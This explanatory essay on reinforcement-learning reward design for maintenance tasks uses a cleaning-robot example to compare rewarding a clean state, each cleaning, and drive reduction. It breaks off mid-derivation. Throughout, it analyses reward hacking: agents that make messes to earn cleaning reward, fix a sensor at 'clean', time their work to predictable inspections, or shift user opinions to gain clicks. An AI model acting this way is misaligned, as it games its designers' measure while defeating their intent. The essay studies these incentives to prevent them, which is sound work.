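# Rewarding a maintained state versus rewarding each act of restoring it

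## Maintenance tasks and the robot that makes messes

In a maintenance task, an agent has to keep some condition in place despite recurring disturbances, with no end point. Examples include keeping a floor clean, a room warm or a body fed. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward, and the designer decides what the score measures. For a maintenance task, the designer can reward time spent in the good condition, each reduction in the distance from it, or each repair. These rewards often favour the same behaviour, but they can favour very different behaviour when the agent is able to cause the problems it is rewarded for repairing.

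The standard example is a cleaning robot, which predates most AI safety research. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) use a vacuuming agent to explain a performance measure, the standard by which an outside observer judges how well an agent has done. They first suggest measuring the amount of dirt the agent cleans up in an eight-hour shift, then add electricity and noise to the measure. In a footnote, they warn that if the score is dirt cleaned up, some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. They say the measure should be how clean the floor is, though that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

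The amount of dirt collected is a worse measure than how clean the floor has been, but someone might choose it because it is easier to track. They can weigh the bag of dirt once, at the end of the shift. To track cleanliness, a person or sensor has to inspect the whole floor repeatedly.

Russell and Norvig still reward the agent for cleaning up dirt in an exercise at the end of the same chapter. The agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses 1 point for each action, and loses 1,000 if it turns itself off away from its home location. The Lisp program for this exercise, *The Vacuum World*, uses the same numbers. It is part of the code written to accompany the textbook, and comments in a companion file, Debian's *basic-env.lisp* (2002), compare the program's routines with "the pseudo-code in the book".

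There is no contradiction here, because the exercise leaves out the conditions that make the measure dangerous. The agent in *The Vacuum World* can suck, move forward, turn and shut off. It cannot put dirt down or fetch more. The program scatters dirt over an 8-by-8 grid at the start, with probability 0.25 per square, and adds none later. Shutting off ends the run. Because the task ends and the agent cannot add dirt, counting the dirt it collects is a good way to find out whether it did its job.

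According to its description, the program awards 100 points for each piece of dirt "vacuumed up", which sounds like a running count of successful acts. The code instead counts the pieces of dirt inside the agent at the moment of scoring. If the students had given their agents a way to empty the bag, an agent that dumped its dirt and sucked it up again would have gained nothing, because each piece would leave the count and then re-enter it. Under a running count, the same trick would have earned extra points. An agent that carried in fresh dirt from outside would still have gained points under the code's rule.

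A later edition of the chapter, still titled *Intelligent Agents*, puts the warning in the main text and uses the same trick that the old code would have prevented. The agent repeatedly cleans up the dirt and dumps it all back on the floor, so it no longer needs a supply from outside. The chapter proposes instead giving one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. A set of course slides, *Structure of Intelligent Agent*, lists both measures, one point per square cleaned up and one point per clean square per time step, with a question mark after each.

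*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the robot into the literature on accidents in machine learning. The paper uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as a running example for five research problems. The mess-making version appears under reward hacking, the paper's term for a solution that formally maximises the designer's objective but perverts its intent. The paper says that a robot that earns reward for cleaning messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". This example takes up one sentence, next to the example of a robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes.

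All of these are thought experiments, and they rest on a deduction: if an agent maximises a score, and making a mess and cleaning it up raises that score more than anything else the agent could do, then the agent will make messes. Either condition can fail. An agent may be unable to make a mess, as in *The Vacuum World*, or may never discover that making and cleaning up messes raises its score.

### Agents, rewards and tasks that do not end

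An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a piece of software or an animal. Reinforcement learning divides the agent's activity into steps. At each step the world is in some state (the floor is dirty, the robot is by the door). The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time.

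Russell and Norvig's performance measure is similar to reward but not identical. A designer can apply a performance measure from outside, after the shift is over, to an agent that has no information about it, whereas a reward arrives during the work and shapes what the agent learns. The footnote's argument still applies to reward, because a learner that maximises reward has the same incentive as a rational agent that maximises its performance measure. But reward adds a practical requirement. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto require that the agent be able to measure its success explicitly, and frequently during its lifespan. A designer who finds it hard to determine how clean a floor is once a day will find it harder to do so at every step.

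Sutton and Barto also separate episodic tasks from continuing ones. An episodic task, such as a game or a trip through a maze, ends when it reaches a terminal state. A continuing task, such as controlling the temperature of a running data centre, has no such state. Maintenance tasks are continuing tasks. The simplest world in the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* has two squares, and a clean square stays clean, so keeping it clean is not quite a maintenance task. Once both squares are clean, the sensible agent does nothing, at least if it loses points for moving. The same chapter then lets clean squares become dirty again, which makes the task maintenance, because the agent should now check occasionally and clean again where needed.

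In an episodic task, the agent can add up its rewards until the end, but in a continuing task the sum usually grows without limit. For example, a robot that earns +1 at every step forever and one that earns +1 at every second step both end up with an infinite total. The total therefore cannot rank them, although the first earns reward at twice the rate.

Discounting is the more common way round this. The designer picks a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay. The agent then maximises

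R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the one after it, and so on. A reward of +1 at every step now has the finite value 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The price is a tilt towards the near future. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later than another counts for about 37 per cent as much. With γ = 0.9 it counts for less than three hundred-thousandths.

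The alternative is average reward, the reward per step over the long run: the total reward for the first T steps divided by T, as T grows without bound. The robot that earns +1 at every step averages 1 and the one that earns it at every second step averages 0.5, which is the ranking we want. Average reward gives no weight to anything that happens only in an opening stretch, however long. It also does not depend on how the good steps are spread out. As *Intelligent Agents* points out, an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks.

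When a problem has finitely many states and actions, a policy that maximizes discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1 also has the highest possible average reward. With a low γ, the two measures can disagree, because an agent that discounts heavily may not accept a lower reward now for a lasting benefit.

### The example room

A single room is enough to set the three rewards against each other. It is either clean or dirty, and it starts clean.

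In a clean room, the agent can wait or spill. If it waits, the room becomes dirty during that step with probability 0.1. If it spills, the room is dirty at the end of the step, and the agent receives no penalty for spilling. In a dirty room, the agent can wait, which leaves the room dirty, or clean, which always makes the room clean by the end of the step but carries an effort penalty of 0.2. This penalty applies each time the agent cleans, whatever else the designer rewards.

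Dirt that arrives while the agent waits is an outside disturbance, a worsening that the agent did not cause. Dirt that the agent spills because the repair pays is a manufactured problem. (In a real office the category is wider, and takes in the drip that a robot could have stopped and let run.)

Three policies cover the behaviour of interest:

- The honest cleaner waits while the room is clean and cleans as soon as it is dirty.
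- The spiller spills whenever the room is clean, cleans it, and spills again.
- The idler waits in every state and never cleans.

Under the honest cleaner, dirt takes an average of 1/0.1 = 10 steps to arrive, and the robot removes it in one more step. A full cycle therefore lasts 11 steps on average, and the room is clean at the end of 10 of them. The spiller's cycle lasts two steps, and the room is clean at the end of one of them. Under the idler, the room stays clean until dirt first arrives, then remains dirty permanently.

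| Policy | Share of steps that end with a clean room | Cleanings per 1,000 steps | Effort cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaner | 10/11, about 91% | about 91 | about 0.018 |
| Spiller | 50% | 500 | 0.1 |
| Idler | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Most people would immediately rank the honest cleaner first, but the order of the other two is less obvious. The spiller's room is at least clean half the time, while the idler leaves the room dirty but makes no effort.

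The rewards need one more piece of vocabulary. The setpoint is the value at which the agent should hold the regulated quantity, here a clean room. The deviation is the distance of the present state from the setpoint, here 0 when the room is clean and 1 when it is dirty. The candidates, each before the effort cost, are:

- State reward: +1 for every step that ends with the room clean.
- Drive-reduction reward: the fall in deviation over the step, so +1 when the room goes from dirty to clean and −1 when it goes from clean to dirty.
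- Event reward: +1 each time the agent cleans a dirty room, with no charge when the room gets dirty.

The name of the drive-reduction reward comes from homeostatic theories of motivation, which call the deviation a drive.

Spilling carries no penalty in this room and cleaning never fails, which both favor an agent that spills. The room also simplifies the designer's job. The reward depends on the true state of the room rather than on a camera image, so an agent cannot gain anything here by fooling its own sensors.

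### Why a ban on repetition fails

Forbidding repeated actions is a poor fix for the spiller, because a maintenance task requires repetition. The honest cleaner cleans about 91 times in 1,000 steps, and every one of those cleanings is intended repetition, meaning repeated behaviour that the designer wants. If the designer rewards only the first cleaning, each later one brings a penalty of 0.2 and no reward, so after the first cleaning the agent does best by becoming the idler.

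A rule against returning to an earlier state does no better than a rule about actions. The spiller goes through a loop, a sequence of steps that returns the world to the state in which it began: clean, dirty, clean. But the honest cleaner goes through the same loop. Restoring a condition means returning the world to an earlier state, so the rule would also forbid maintenance.

A limit on the number of cleanings would not reliably distinguish the two policies. When the probability of dirt is 0.1, the honest cleaner cleans about once in 11 steps and the robot that makes messes cleans about once in 2. But when the probability is 1, as in a workshop where sawdust falls all day, the honest cleaner also cleans every second step. The room then alternates between clean and dirty under either policy, with the same number of cleanings. Only the cause of the dirt differs, and neither the room's states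 nor the number of cleanings shows it.

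## The case for rewarding the state

A designer who wants to reward cleaning only when the dirt came from outside needs a separate record of where it came from if neither the room's states nor the number of cleanings shows who made a mess. A state reward doesn't need that record, because the agent earns +1 for every step that ends with the room clean, regardless of who made the last mess. The agent has a reason not to make messes because each one reduces the number of steps that earn the reward.

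Russell and Norvig's general rule is to base a performance measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how the designer thinks the agent should behave. People want cleaning only when there is dirt, and they would rather have no dirt in the first place. A reward for each cleaning doesn't reflect this. Someone who chooses that reward has probably pictured a good cleaner at work and rewarded the most visible thing it does. Students still learn the rule from the same robot, for example in Drake University's course slides, *Intelligent Agents and Environments*.

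### The room under event reward and state reward

Justifying the rule requires working out how much reward an agent collects under each scheme. This is easy in the example room, because each policy either repeats a cycle or stops collecting reward. According to the renewal-reward theorem, the long-run average reward equals the expected reward in one cycle divided by the expected length of the cycle (LibreTexts, *Renewal-reward Processes and Ensemble-averages*). The cycles must be independent and statistically alike, which they are here because a room that has just become clean again has the same prospects as it had at the start. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, uses this property of cycles to estimate a policy's reward from a single run.

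Under event reward, the honest cleaner earns 1 for each cleaning and loses 0.2 for the effort, for a net 0.8 per cycle. Its cycle lasts 11 steps on average, so it earns 0.8/11, or about 0.073, per step. The spiller earns the same 0.8 every two steps, or 0.40 per step, which is five and a half times as much.

Under state reward, the honest cleaner's average cycle has ten steps that end with a clean room, nine in which it waits and one in which it cleans. Subtracting 0.2 for effort leaves 9.8 points per cycle, or about 0.89 per step. The spiller gets one clean step per cycle and loses 0.2 for effort, so it again averages 0.40 per step. The idler earns an average of 9 points before dirt first arrives and nothing afterward, so its long-run average is 0.

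| Policy | Event reward, average per step | State reward, average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaner | 0.8/11, about 0.073 | 9.8/11, about 0.89 |
| Spiller | 0.8/2 = 0.40 | 0.8/2 = 0.40 |
| Idler | 0 | 0 |

An agent that spills and then cleans up earns exactly as much under state reward as under event reward. State reward does not penalize the spill, and it gives the agent a point each time it restores the room. But waiting in a clean room also earns the agent points under state reward, while event reward gives it nothing for that.

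Suppose the room is clean and no dust will fall for two steps. Under state reward, an agent earns 2 points by waiting twice and 0.8 by spilling and then cleaning. Under event reward, spilling and then cleaning still earns 0.8, but waiting twice earns 0.

The table leaves out one policy, spilling and then leaving the dirt, which averages 0 under both rewards. With two states and two actions in each, there are no other deterministic policies. An agent cannot do better by choosing its actions at random because, as Dai notes, a deterministic policy can reach the highest possible average. So the spiller's policy is the best available under event reward, and the honest cleaner's is the best under state reward.

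Discounting does not change this. Under state reward, the honest cleaner's policy is the best one for every discount factor below 1. Under event reward, the spiller's is the best one for every discount factor above 0. (At exactly 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and neither spilling nor waiting earns anything on the next step.)

The honest cleaner still cleans about 9 times in 100 steps. Each cleaning, whether the first or the ninetieth, incurs a penalty of 0.2 and brings ten clean steps on average. The agent therefore keeps cleaning as intended, without any rule limiting how often it may repeat itself.

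Under event reward, no number of points per cleaning makes the honest cleaner's policy the only best one. If the agent earns r points per cleaning, the honest cleaner averages (r − 0.2)/11 and the spiller averages (r − 0.2)/2. The spiller therefore earns more when r is above 0.2, the idler does best when r is below 0.2 because the other two lose points, and all three average 0 when r is exactly 0.2. To fix this, the designer would have to add something else, such as a penalty for messes or a limit on the total reward for cleaning. Under state reward, the number of points hardly matters, because the honest cleaner's policy is the best one whenever a clean step earns more than 0.02 points.

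### Every cleaning needs a mess

No price works because the room cannot become clean twice without becoming dirty in between. The two changes alternate, so over any period their numbers differ by at most one. LibreTexts' *Birth Death Processes* makes the same argument for quantities that move up and down one level at a time, such as the length of a queue. Even when the moves are random, the number of moves from one level to the next is always within one of the number of moves back. A difference of one has no effect on the long-run average.

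Rewarding each cleaning therefore amounts to rewarding each mess. Write m for the number of messes per step over the long run, s for the share of steps that end with the room clean, and c for the effort cost of a cleaning. The averages are:

- Event reward: (1 − c) × m
- State reward: s − c × m

Under event reward, the agent gains from each mess it cleans up, as long as the effort of cleaning takes away less than 1 point. With c = 0.2, it gains 0.8 points per mess. Under state reward, an agent that cleans up at once loses 1.2 points per mess, 1 for the step that ends dirty and 0.2 for the effort of cleaning. Each mess then makes exactly one step end dirty, so s = 1 − m and the average reward is 1 − 1.2m. That is 0.89 for the honest cleaner (m = 1/11) and 0.40 for the spiller (m = 1/2). If the agent leaves the dirt for longer, it loses another point for each extra step.

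Before subtracting the penalty for effort, the long-run average of the state reward is the share of time the room is clean. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) use the same construction. They describe a process that switches on and off and earns one unit of reward per unit of time while it is on, so its long-run average reward is the fraction of time it spends on. In the example room, spilling can only lower this fraction, because a clean room ends the step clean with probability 0.9 if the agent waits, but always ends it dirty if the agent spills.

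In the workshop where sawdust falls at every step, the room gets just as dirty whether the agent waits or spills, and both policies average 0.40 under state reward. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer waiting, but its spills do no harm.

Real floors have more than two conditions. A designer could set a threshold of dirtiness and reward the agent each time it brings the floor back below it. This has the same flaw. According to another set of IISc lecture notes, if you divide the states of a random process of this kind into two groups, in the long run it moves from the first group to the second at the same rate as it moves back. So wherever the designer sets the threshold, the floor comes back below it as often as it goes above it.

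Rewarding the agent by the weight of dirt it collects does not help. The dirt in the bag equals the dirt on the floor at the start, plus any that has arrived since, minus any still on the floor. Because a floor can hold only so much dirt, in the long run the bag fills, on average, only as fast as dirt arrives. Rewarding weight therefore rewards the arrival of dirt, including any the agent brings in.

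Paying by weight also gives the agent little reason to be prompt. Suppose 10 grams of dust settle on an office floor every day, whatever the robot does. A robot that cleans daily and one that cleans monthly both collect 10 grams a day on average. If every outing has an effort cost, the monthly cleaner comes out ahead, although the floor has been dirty for most of the month. Under state reward, the monthly cleaner earns nothing on those days. (In the example room, event reward does give some reason to be prompt, but only because new dirt cannot arrive until the old dirt is gone.)

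If an agent can't influence how much dirt arrives, rewarding each act of cleaning gives it no reason to make messes. The agent in *The Vacuum World* had no such influence because the program scattered all the dirt in advance. In the example room without the spill action, the honest cleaner does better than the idler under both rewards. The two rewards conflict once the agent can affect how often the room gets dirty, which it can do without spilling anything.

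### Closing the window

Suppose the room has an open window, and closing it halves the rate at which dirt arrives. Dirt then takes 20 steps to arrive on average instead of 10, and the honest cleaner's cycle lasts 21 steps. Suppose also that opening a second window doubles the original rate, so dirt takes 5 steps on average. The agent cannot spill. It cleans as soon as the room is dirty and chooses only how to set the windows.

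| Windows | Average wait for dirt | Event reward, average per step | State reward, average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 5 steps | 0.8/6, about 0.133 | 4.8/6 = 0.80 |
| One open | 10 steps | 0.8/11, about 0.073 | 9.8/11, about 0.89 |
| Both closed | 20 steps | 0.8/21, about 0.038 | 19.8/21, about 0.94 |

Under event reward, closing the window nearly halves the agent's reward, because less dust comes in for it to clean. Opening the second window raises its reward by more than 80 per cent. The agent therefore still has an incentive to have more dirt after the spill action is removed, although it has lost the fastest way of getting it. The extra dust from the second window is still a problem the agent has manufactured, even though it touches the dirt only to clean it up.

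Under state reward, the agent earns more with the windows closed and cleans less, about 48 times in 1,000 steps instead of 91. Most people would want this from a cleaner.

An agent maximizing average reward would even accept any one-off penalty for closing the window, because the extra 0.05 points per step continue forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would accept a penalty of up to about 5.2 points, equal to the effort of 26 cleanings. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept only about half a point. An agent that discounts heavily may therefore leave the window open even under state reward, and clean up the dust as it comes.

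Russell and Norvig remark that a vacuum-cleaning agent does better if it learns to predict where and when more dirt will appear. This is true under both rewards, since a robot that knows where dirt will land can get there sooner. But only rewarding the state gives the robot a reason to use that knowledge to keep the dirt from landing.

Prevention sometimes makes things worse for a while, and a state reward still allows it. Suppose the agent can wax the floor before each cleaning, at no extra effort. With wax, dirt takes 20 steps to arrive instead of 10, but the room counts as dirty during waxing. If waxing takes one step, the cycle lasts 22 steps and the agent averages 19.8/22 = 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it earns without wax. If waxing takes two steps, the average drops to 19.8/23 = 0.86, and the agent does better without wax.

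### A mess as a means to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes incentives like these in terms of cause and effect. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (the quantity it maximises), and others for the rest of the relevant world. Arrows run from causes to effects.

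They then ask whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. Imagine that the agent could choose how its decision affects X separately from everything else the decision does. If that choice would make a difference to the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. Formally, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's utility, and U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes before it decides.

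Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility when the user clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, but the system still has a reason to recommend posts the user would like.

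The test gives the same result for event reward and state reward because it shows only that an incentive to control messes is possible, not whether the agent gains from more messes or fewer. Under event reward, a path runs from the agent's decision to the mess, then to the cleaning, and then to the reward, so the mess is a means to reward. Under state reward, a path also runs from the decision to the mess, then to the condition of the room, and then to the reward.

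Putting numbers into the definition settles this. The analysis covers a single decision, but it can also cover a series of decisions if the agent's later behaviour is fixed in advance. In this case, the example room starts clean and runs for two steps. The agent decides whether to spill or wait on the first step, then acts as the honest cleaner would on the second.

Under event reward, the agent's best decision is to spill, which earns 0.8. If we replace the resulting mess with whatever would have happened had the agent waited, there is dirt to clean only one time in ten, and the expected reward falls to 0.08. Under state reward, by contrast, the best decision is to wait, which earns an average of 1.79 points over the two steps. Adding the mess that a spill would have caused lowers the expected reward to 0.80.

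The incentive under state reward is worth keeping because it also gives the agent a reason to close the window. A designer could follow the recommender example and reward the agent for the dirt that a model predicts would have arrived without its interference. If the prediction were truly independent of the agent's actions, neither spilling dirt nor closing the window would earn anything extra, though closing the window would still save the agent effort.

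Everitt and colleagues do not count side effects as incentives of this kind, since an agent may affect something without using it as a means to anything. A robot that tracks mud across the floor may only be trying to reach its charger. The choice of reward still affects what the robot learns to do about the mud, because state reward gives it a reason to wipe its wheels and event reward gives it a reason not to.

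The graphical test also requires the designer to know what causes what, as its authors acknowledge. In a real office, a designer is unlikely to know every way a robot can affect the dirt. This is a bigger problem under event reward, because the robot could use any overlooked way of making a mess to earn reward for cleaning it up. Under state reward, making the mess would usually just reduce the robot's reward.

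### What the argument assumes

All of this assumes that the reward depends on the true condition of the room. Russell and Norvig argue that performance should be judged by states of the environment, not by the agent's opinion of its own success, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself. A reward based on a sensor reading has a similar problem. An agent that could fix the reading at "clean" and then do nothing would earn 1 point per step, more than the 0.89 earned by an agent that actually cleans.

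Random errors do much less damage. Suppose the sensor that determines the reward misreads the room on one step in ten, whatever the agent does. A clean step then earns 0.9 points on average and a dirty one 0.1. The honest cleaner averages 0.81, the spiller 0.40 and the idler 0.10, so the ranking stays the same. The argument depends on the errors being independent of the agent's behaviour and on the sensor being right more often than wrong.

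Rewarding a clean room does not require inspecting it at every step, which is the work that weighing the bag avoided. The designer can inspect one step in 20, chosen at random, and give the agent 20 points if the room is clean. The expected reward per step is the same as before, so the same policy is best. This works only if the agent cannot tell when an inspection is coming, since otherwise it could leave the room dirty and clean it just in time. Rarer, larger rewards may also be harder to learn from, even when their average is right.

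The measurement also has to cover what the designer cares about. A robot that earns points for one clean room has no reason to keep the corridor clean. The points also give it a reason to keep dirt out of the room, whether by closing a window or by keeping out people with muddy shoes.

The other assumption is that the effort of cleaning takes away fewer points than the resulting clean time earns. This leaves a wide margin in the example room, where a cleaning produces ten clean steps on average. Under average reward, the honest cleaner does better than the idler there as long as the effort takes away less than 10 points. The margin shrinks if dirt comes back quickly. In the sawdust workshop, a cleaning produces a single clean step, so the agent will clean only if the effort takes away less than 1 point. Discounting also shrinks the margin, because the effort comes at once and most of the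 clean time comes later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit in the example room is about 5.3 points.

Without a penalty for effort, the agent would clean more readily but would have no reason to avoid useless work. In Russell and Norvig's world of two squares that stay clean once cleaned, a robot that shuttles between them forever earns as many points as any other, close to 2,000 over 1,000 steps. With a one-point penalty for each move, as in the Drake University slides, it would lose about half of those points.

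The designer therefore has to decide how long the room must stay clean to justify the effort of cleaning it. If the penalty for effort reflects electricity, noise and wear, the agent is right to stop cleaning when the penalty outweighs the reward for a clean room. But if the designer has set the penalty too high, the agent will let the room get dirty and never clean it.

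## The case for rewarding each reduction in the deviation

Under a drive-reduction reward, the agent gains a point when the room goes from dirty to clean and loses a point when it goes from clean to dirty. Event reward gives the point for cleaning but doesn't deduct one for dirtying, so the agent can gain points by spilling things and cleaning them up. With the deduction, cleaning up a spill only regains the point the agent lost by making it.

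The idea comes from psychology. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull argued that animals learn by reducing their drives, so food reinforces a hungry rat's behaviour because it relieves the hunger. His theory became the dominant account of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, though critics raised several objections. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) revived it in mathematical form by combining it with reinforcement learning. Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) developed the theory at length and added simulations.

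Reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get reward, but not what makes something rewarding. Models of homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, explain when an animal has a need, but not how it learns the series of actions that meets the need. Defining reward as the reduction of a need would let each theory fill the gap in the other. It would also avoid the circular claim that animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek, because anyone can observe whether a body stays stable.

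### The drive function

Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, h₁ to h_N, each with its own setpoint, h₁* to h_N*. The drive D measures how far the whole list is from its setpoints:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

With a single quantity and n = m, the drive equals the deviation, as in the example room. The model for animals uses n > m > 1, so the drive grows faster than the deviation.

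Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, so the drive for a single quantity is the square of the deviation. An animal that is 10 units short of food and eats a meal of 2 units lowers its drive from 100 to 64, for a reward of 36. If it is only 4 units short, the same meal earns 12. If it is already at the setpoint, the meal puts it 2 units above and earns −4. Event reward would give the same amount in all three cases.

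A drive of this shape fits several experimental findings. Hungrier rats work harder for a pellet, and rats also work harder for larger helpings. A strong need makes rewards that meet other needs less appealing, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The animal also avoids risk, because a rare large deviation raises the drive more than many small ones. This is modest evidence for the theory, since Keramati and Gutkin choose the free parameters n and m to produce these patterns.

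### How the rewards add up

Their main result does not depend on the shape of the drive. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, counts against the agent when it arrives in that state and in its favour when it leaves, one step later and so multiplied by γ. Together the two come to −(1 − γ)D₁. Doing the same for the others gives

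D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The long bracket is the discounted sum of deviations. The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy that collects the most reward also keeps this sum lowest.

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, but a maintenance task has no end. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out a related weakness in the original model. In that model, the animal's internal state does not change while it does nothing, so it needs to reach the setpoint only once and can then rest forever. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, say the model treats homeostasis as an episodic event.

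The result survives in an endless task as long as the drive cannot grow without limit, because discounting shrinks whatever is left over at the far end to nothing. The 2021 paper proves a version for continuous time, with a body that keeps drifting whether or not the agent acts:

V = d + ln(γ) × J

Here V is the discounted total of future reward, d is the present drive and J is the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, a higher J again means less reward.

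Dai notes that discounting by γ is equivalent, on average, to a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the run ends and the agent earns nothing more. Over a run that ends, the undiscounted drive-reduction rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. So the agent does well if the room is clean when the run ends. Since it cannot know when that will be, its only way to prepare is to keep the room clean all the time.

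An agent therefore loses by making a mess just to clean it up. With γ = 0.9, an agent that spills something in a clean room loses 1 point at once. Cleaning up a step later earns back 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, where 0.2 is the effort of cleaning. Even with no effort, it would earn back only 0.9. The agent still gains by cleaning whenever an outside disturbance dirties the room, however often that happens, because each cleaning earns a point.

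### What happens without discounting

If γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the deviations drop out of the sum, leaving only the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Two paths with the same endpoints are then worth the same, even if one goes straight to the setpoint and the other passes through deviations that threaten the animal's life. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable.

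They illustrate this with an hour's walk over a hill between a drop-off point and a pick-up point, where height represents drive. A walker who cares more about the near future goes down quickly and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. Without discounting, the sum of the changes in height, which is what their reward measures, depends only on the two endpoints. They write that the summed height does, but this is a slip, since a walker who spends the hour on the summit has a larger summed height than one who spends it in the valley.

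Their conclusion also applies only to agents whose reward is the change in the drive. An agent with a state reward does not need to discount. In the example room, the honest cleaner already earned the highest average reward.

Drive reduction works badly with average reward, because the best policy is then never to clean. Messes and cleanings balance in the long run, so the losses and gains cancel and only the effort of cleaning is left.

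### A shaping term and a small penalty

With discounting, the drive-reduction reward works like a reward for the room's condition, although it looks like a reward for restoring the room. A machine learning result separates the two parts of this reward.

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which they call shaping. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extras and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, the potential, and adds

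F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

to the reward for each step. Added up with discounting over an endless run, all of these terms cancel except −Φ of the first state. (The potential has to stay within limits, as the drive did above.) The agent gets that total whatever it does, so the best policies stay the same. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, puts it, no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. Extra rewards of any other form can make a worse policy look best, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds, unless the designer knows more about the task.

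Now let the potential be the drive with its sign reversed, so Φ = −D. The shaping term becomes D(now) − γD(next), and a line of algebra gives

D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

The square bracket is pure shaping and has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is a penalty for the state the agent ends up in. With γ = 0.9, the four things that can happen in the example room break down like this, before effort:

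| Change in the room | Drive-reduction reward | Shaping part | State penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty to clean | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Clean to dirty | −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Stays dirty | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stays clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large values for cleaning and getting dirty are almost all shaping. The agent's only incentive to keep the room clean is a penalty of 0.1 for every step that ends with the room dirty, which is a state reward shifted down. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that a 2024 paper by Yoshida and others showed how the homeostatic reward can be related to shaping.

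A designer should therefore be careful about changing the formula. Someone who knows about shaping might "correct" the drive-reduction reward to D(now) − γD(next), the standard form for a shaping reward. If the agent has no other reward, this removes its only reason to clean. An agent that idles in a dirty room would earn 0.1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1 point, exactly what it would get for cleaning once.

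Shaping is worth keeping even if it does not change the best policy, because it changes what the agent experiences while learning. With γ = 0.99 and only the state penalty, the agent loses 0.01 points for each dirty step and has to work out over many steps that cleaning would have avoided a long series of these losses. Under drive reduction, it earns a whole point at the moment it cleans.

In a common family of learning methods, the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora shows that, with these methods, an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them that starts with Φ added to all its estimates. So a drive-reduction agent that begins with every estimate at zero learns just like a state-penalty agent that begins by assuming a dirty room is worth 1 point less than a clean one. That is a sensible starting assumption,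 and the designer could build it in directly. The help that shaping can give is also limited. Dai finds that it changes the reward an agent gives up in getting from one state to another, which affects how fast the agent can learn, by at most a factor of two.

Designers of robots with simulated emotions have based those emotions on both the level of a drive and its change. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, survey 52 papers, several of which define a robot's well-being as a constant minus its drive. In one of these, the level of well-being is the emotion, while in another the robot is "happy" when its well-being rises and "unhappy" when it falls.

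### Simulated animals

Hull's theory had trouble explaining animals that act before they have a need. Rats shiver at a signal that they are about to be put somewhere cold, and their temperature rises above normal. This increases a drive, so on a simple reading of Hull, rats should not do it.

Keramati and Gutkin work through this case. Suppose the cold will lower an animal's temperature by l degrees, and the animal can shiver beforehand to raise it by k degrees. It is then k degrees too warm for one step and l − k degrees too cold for the next, after which it returns to normal. Its total reward comes to

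−(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)]

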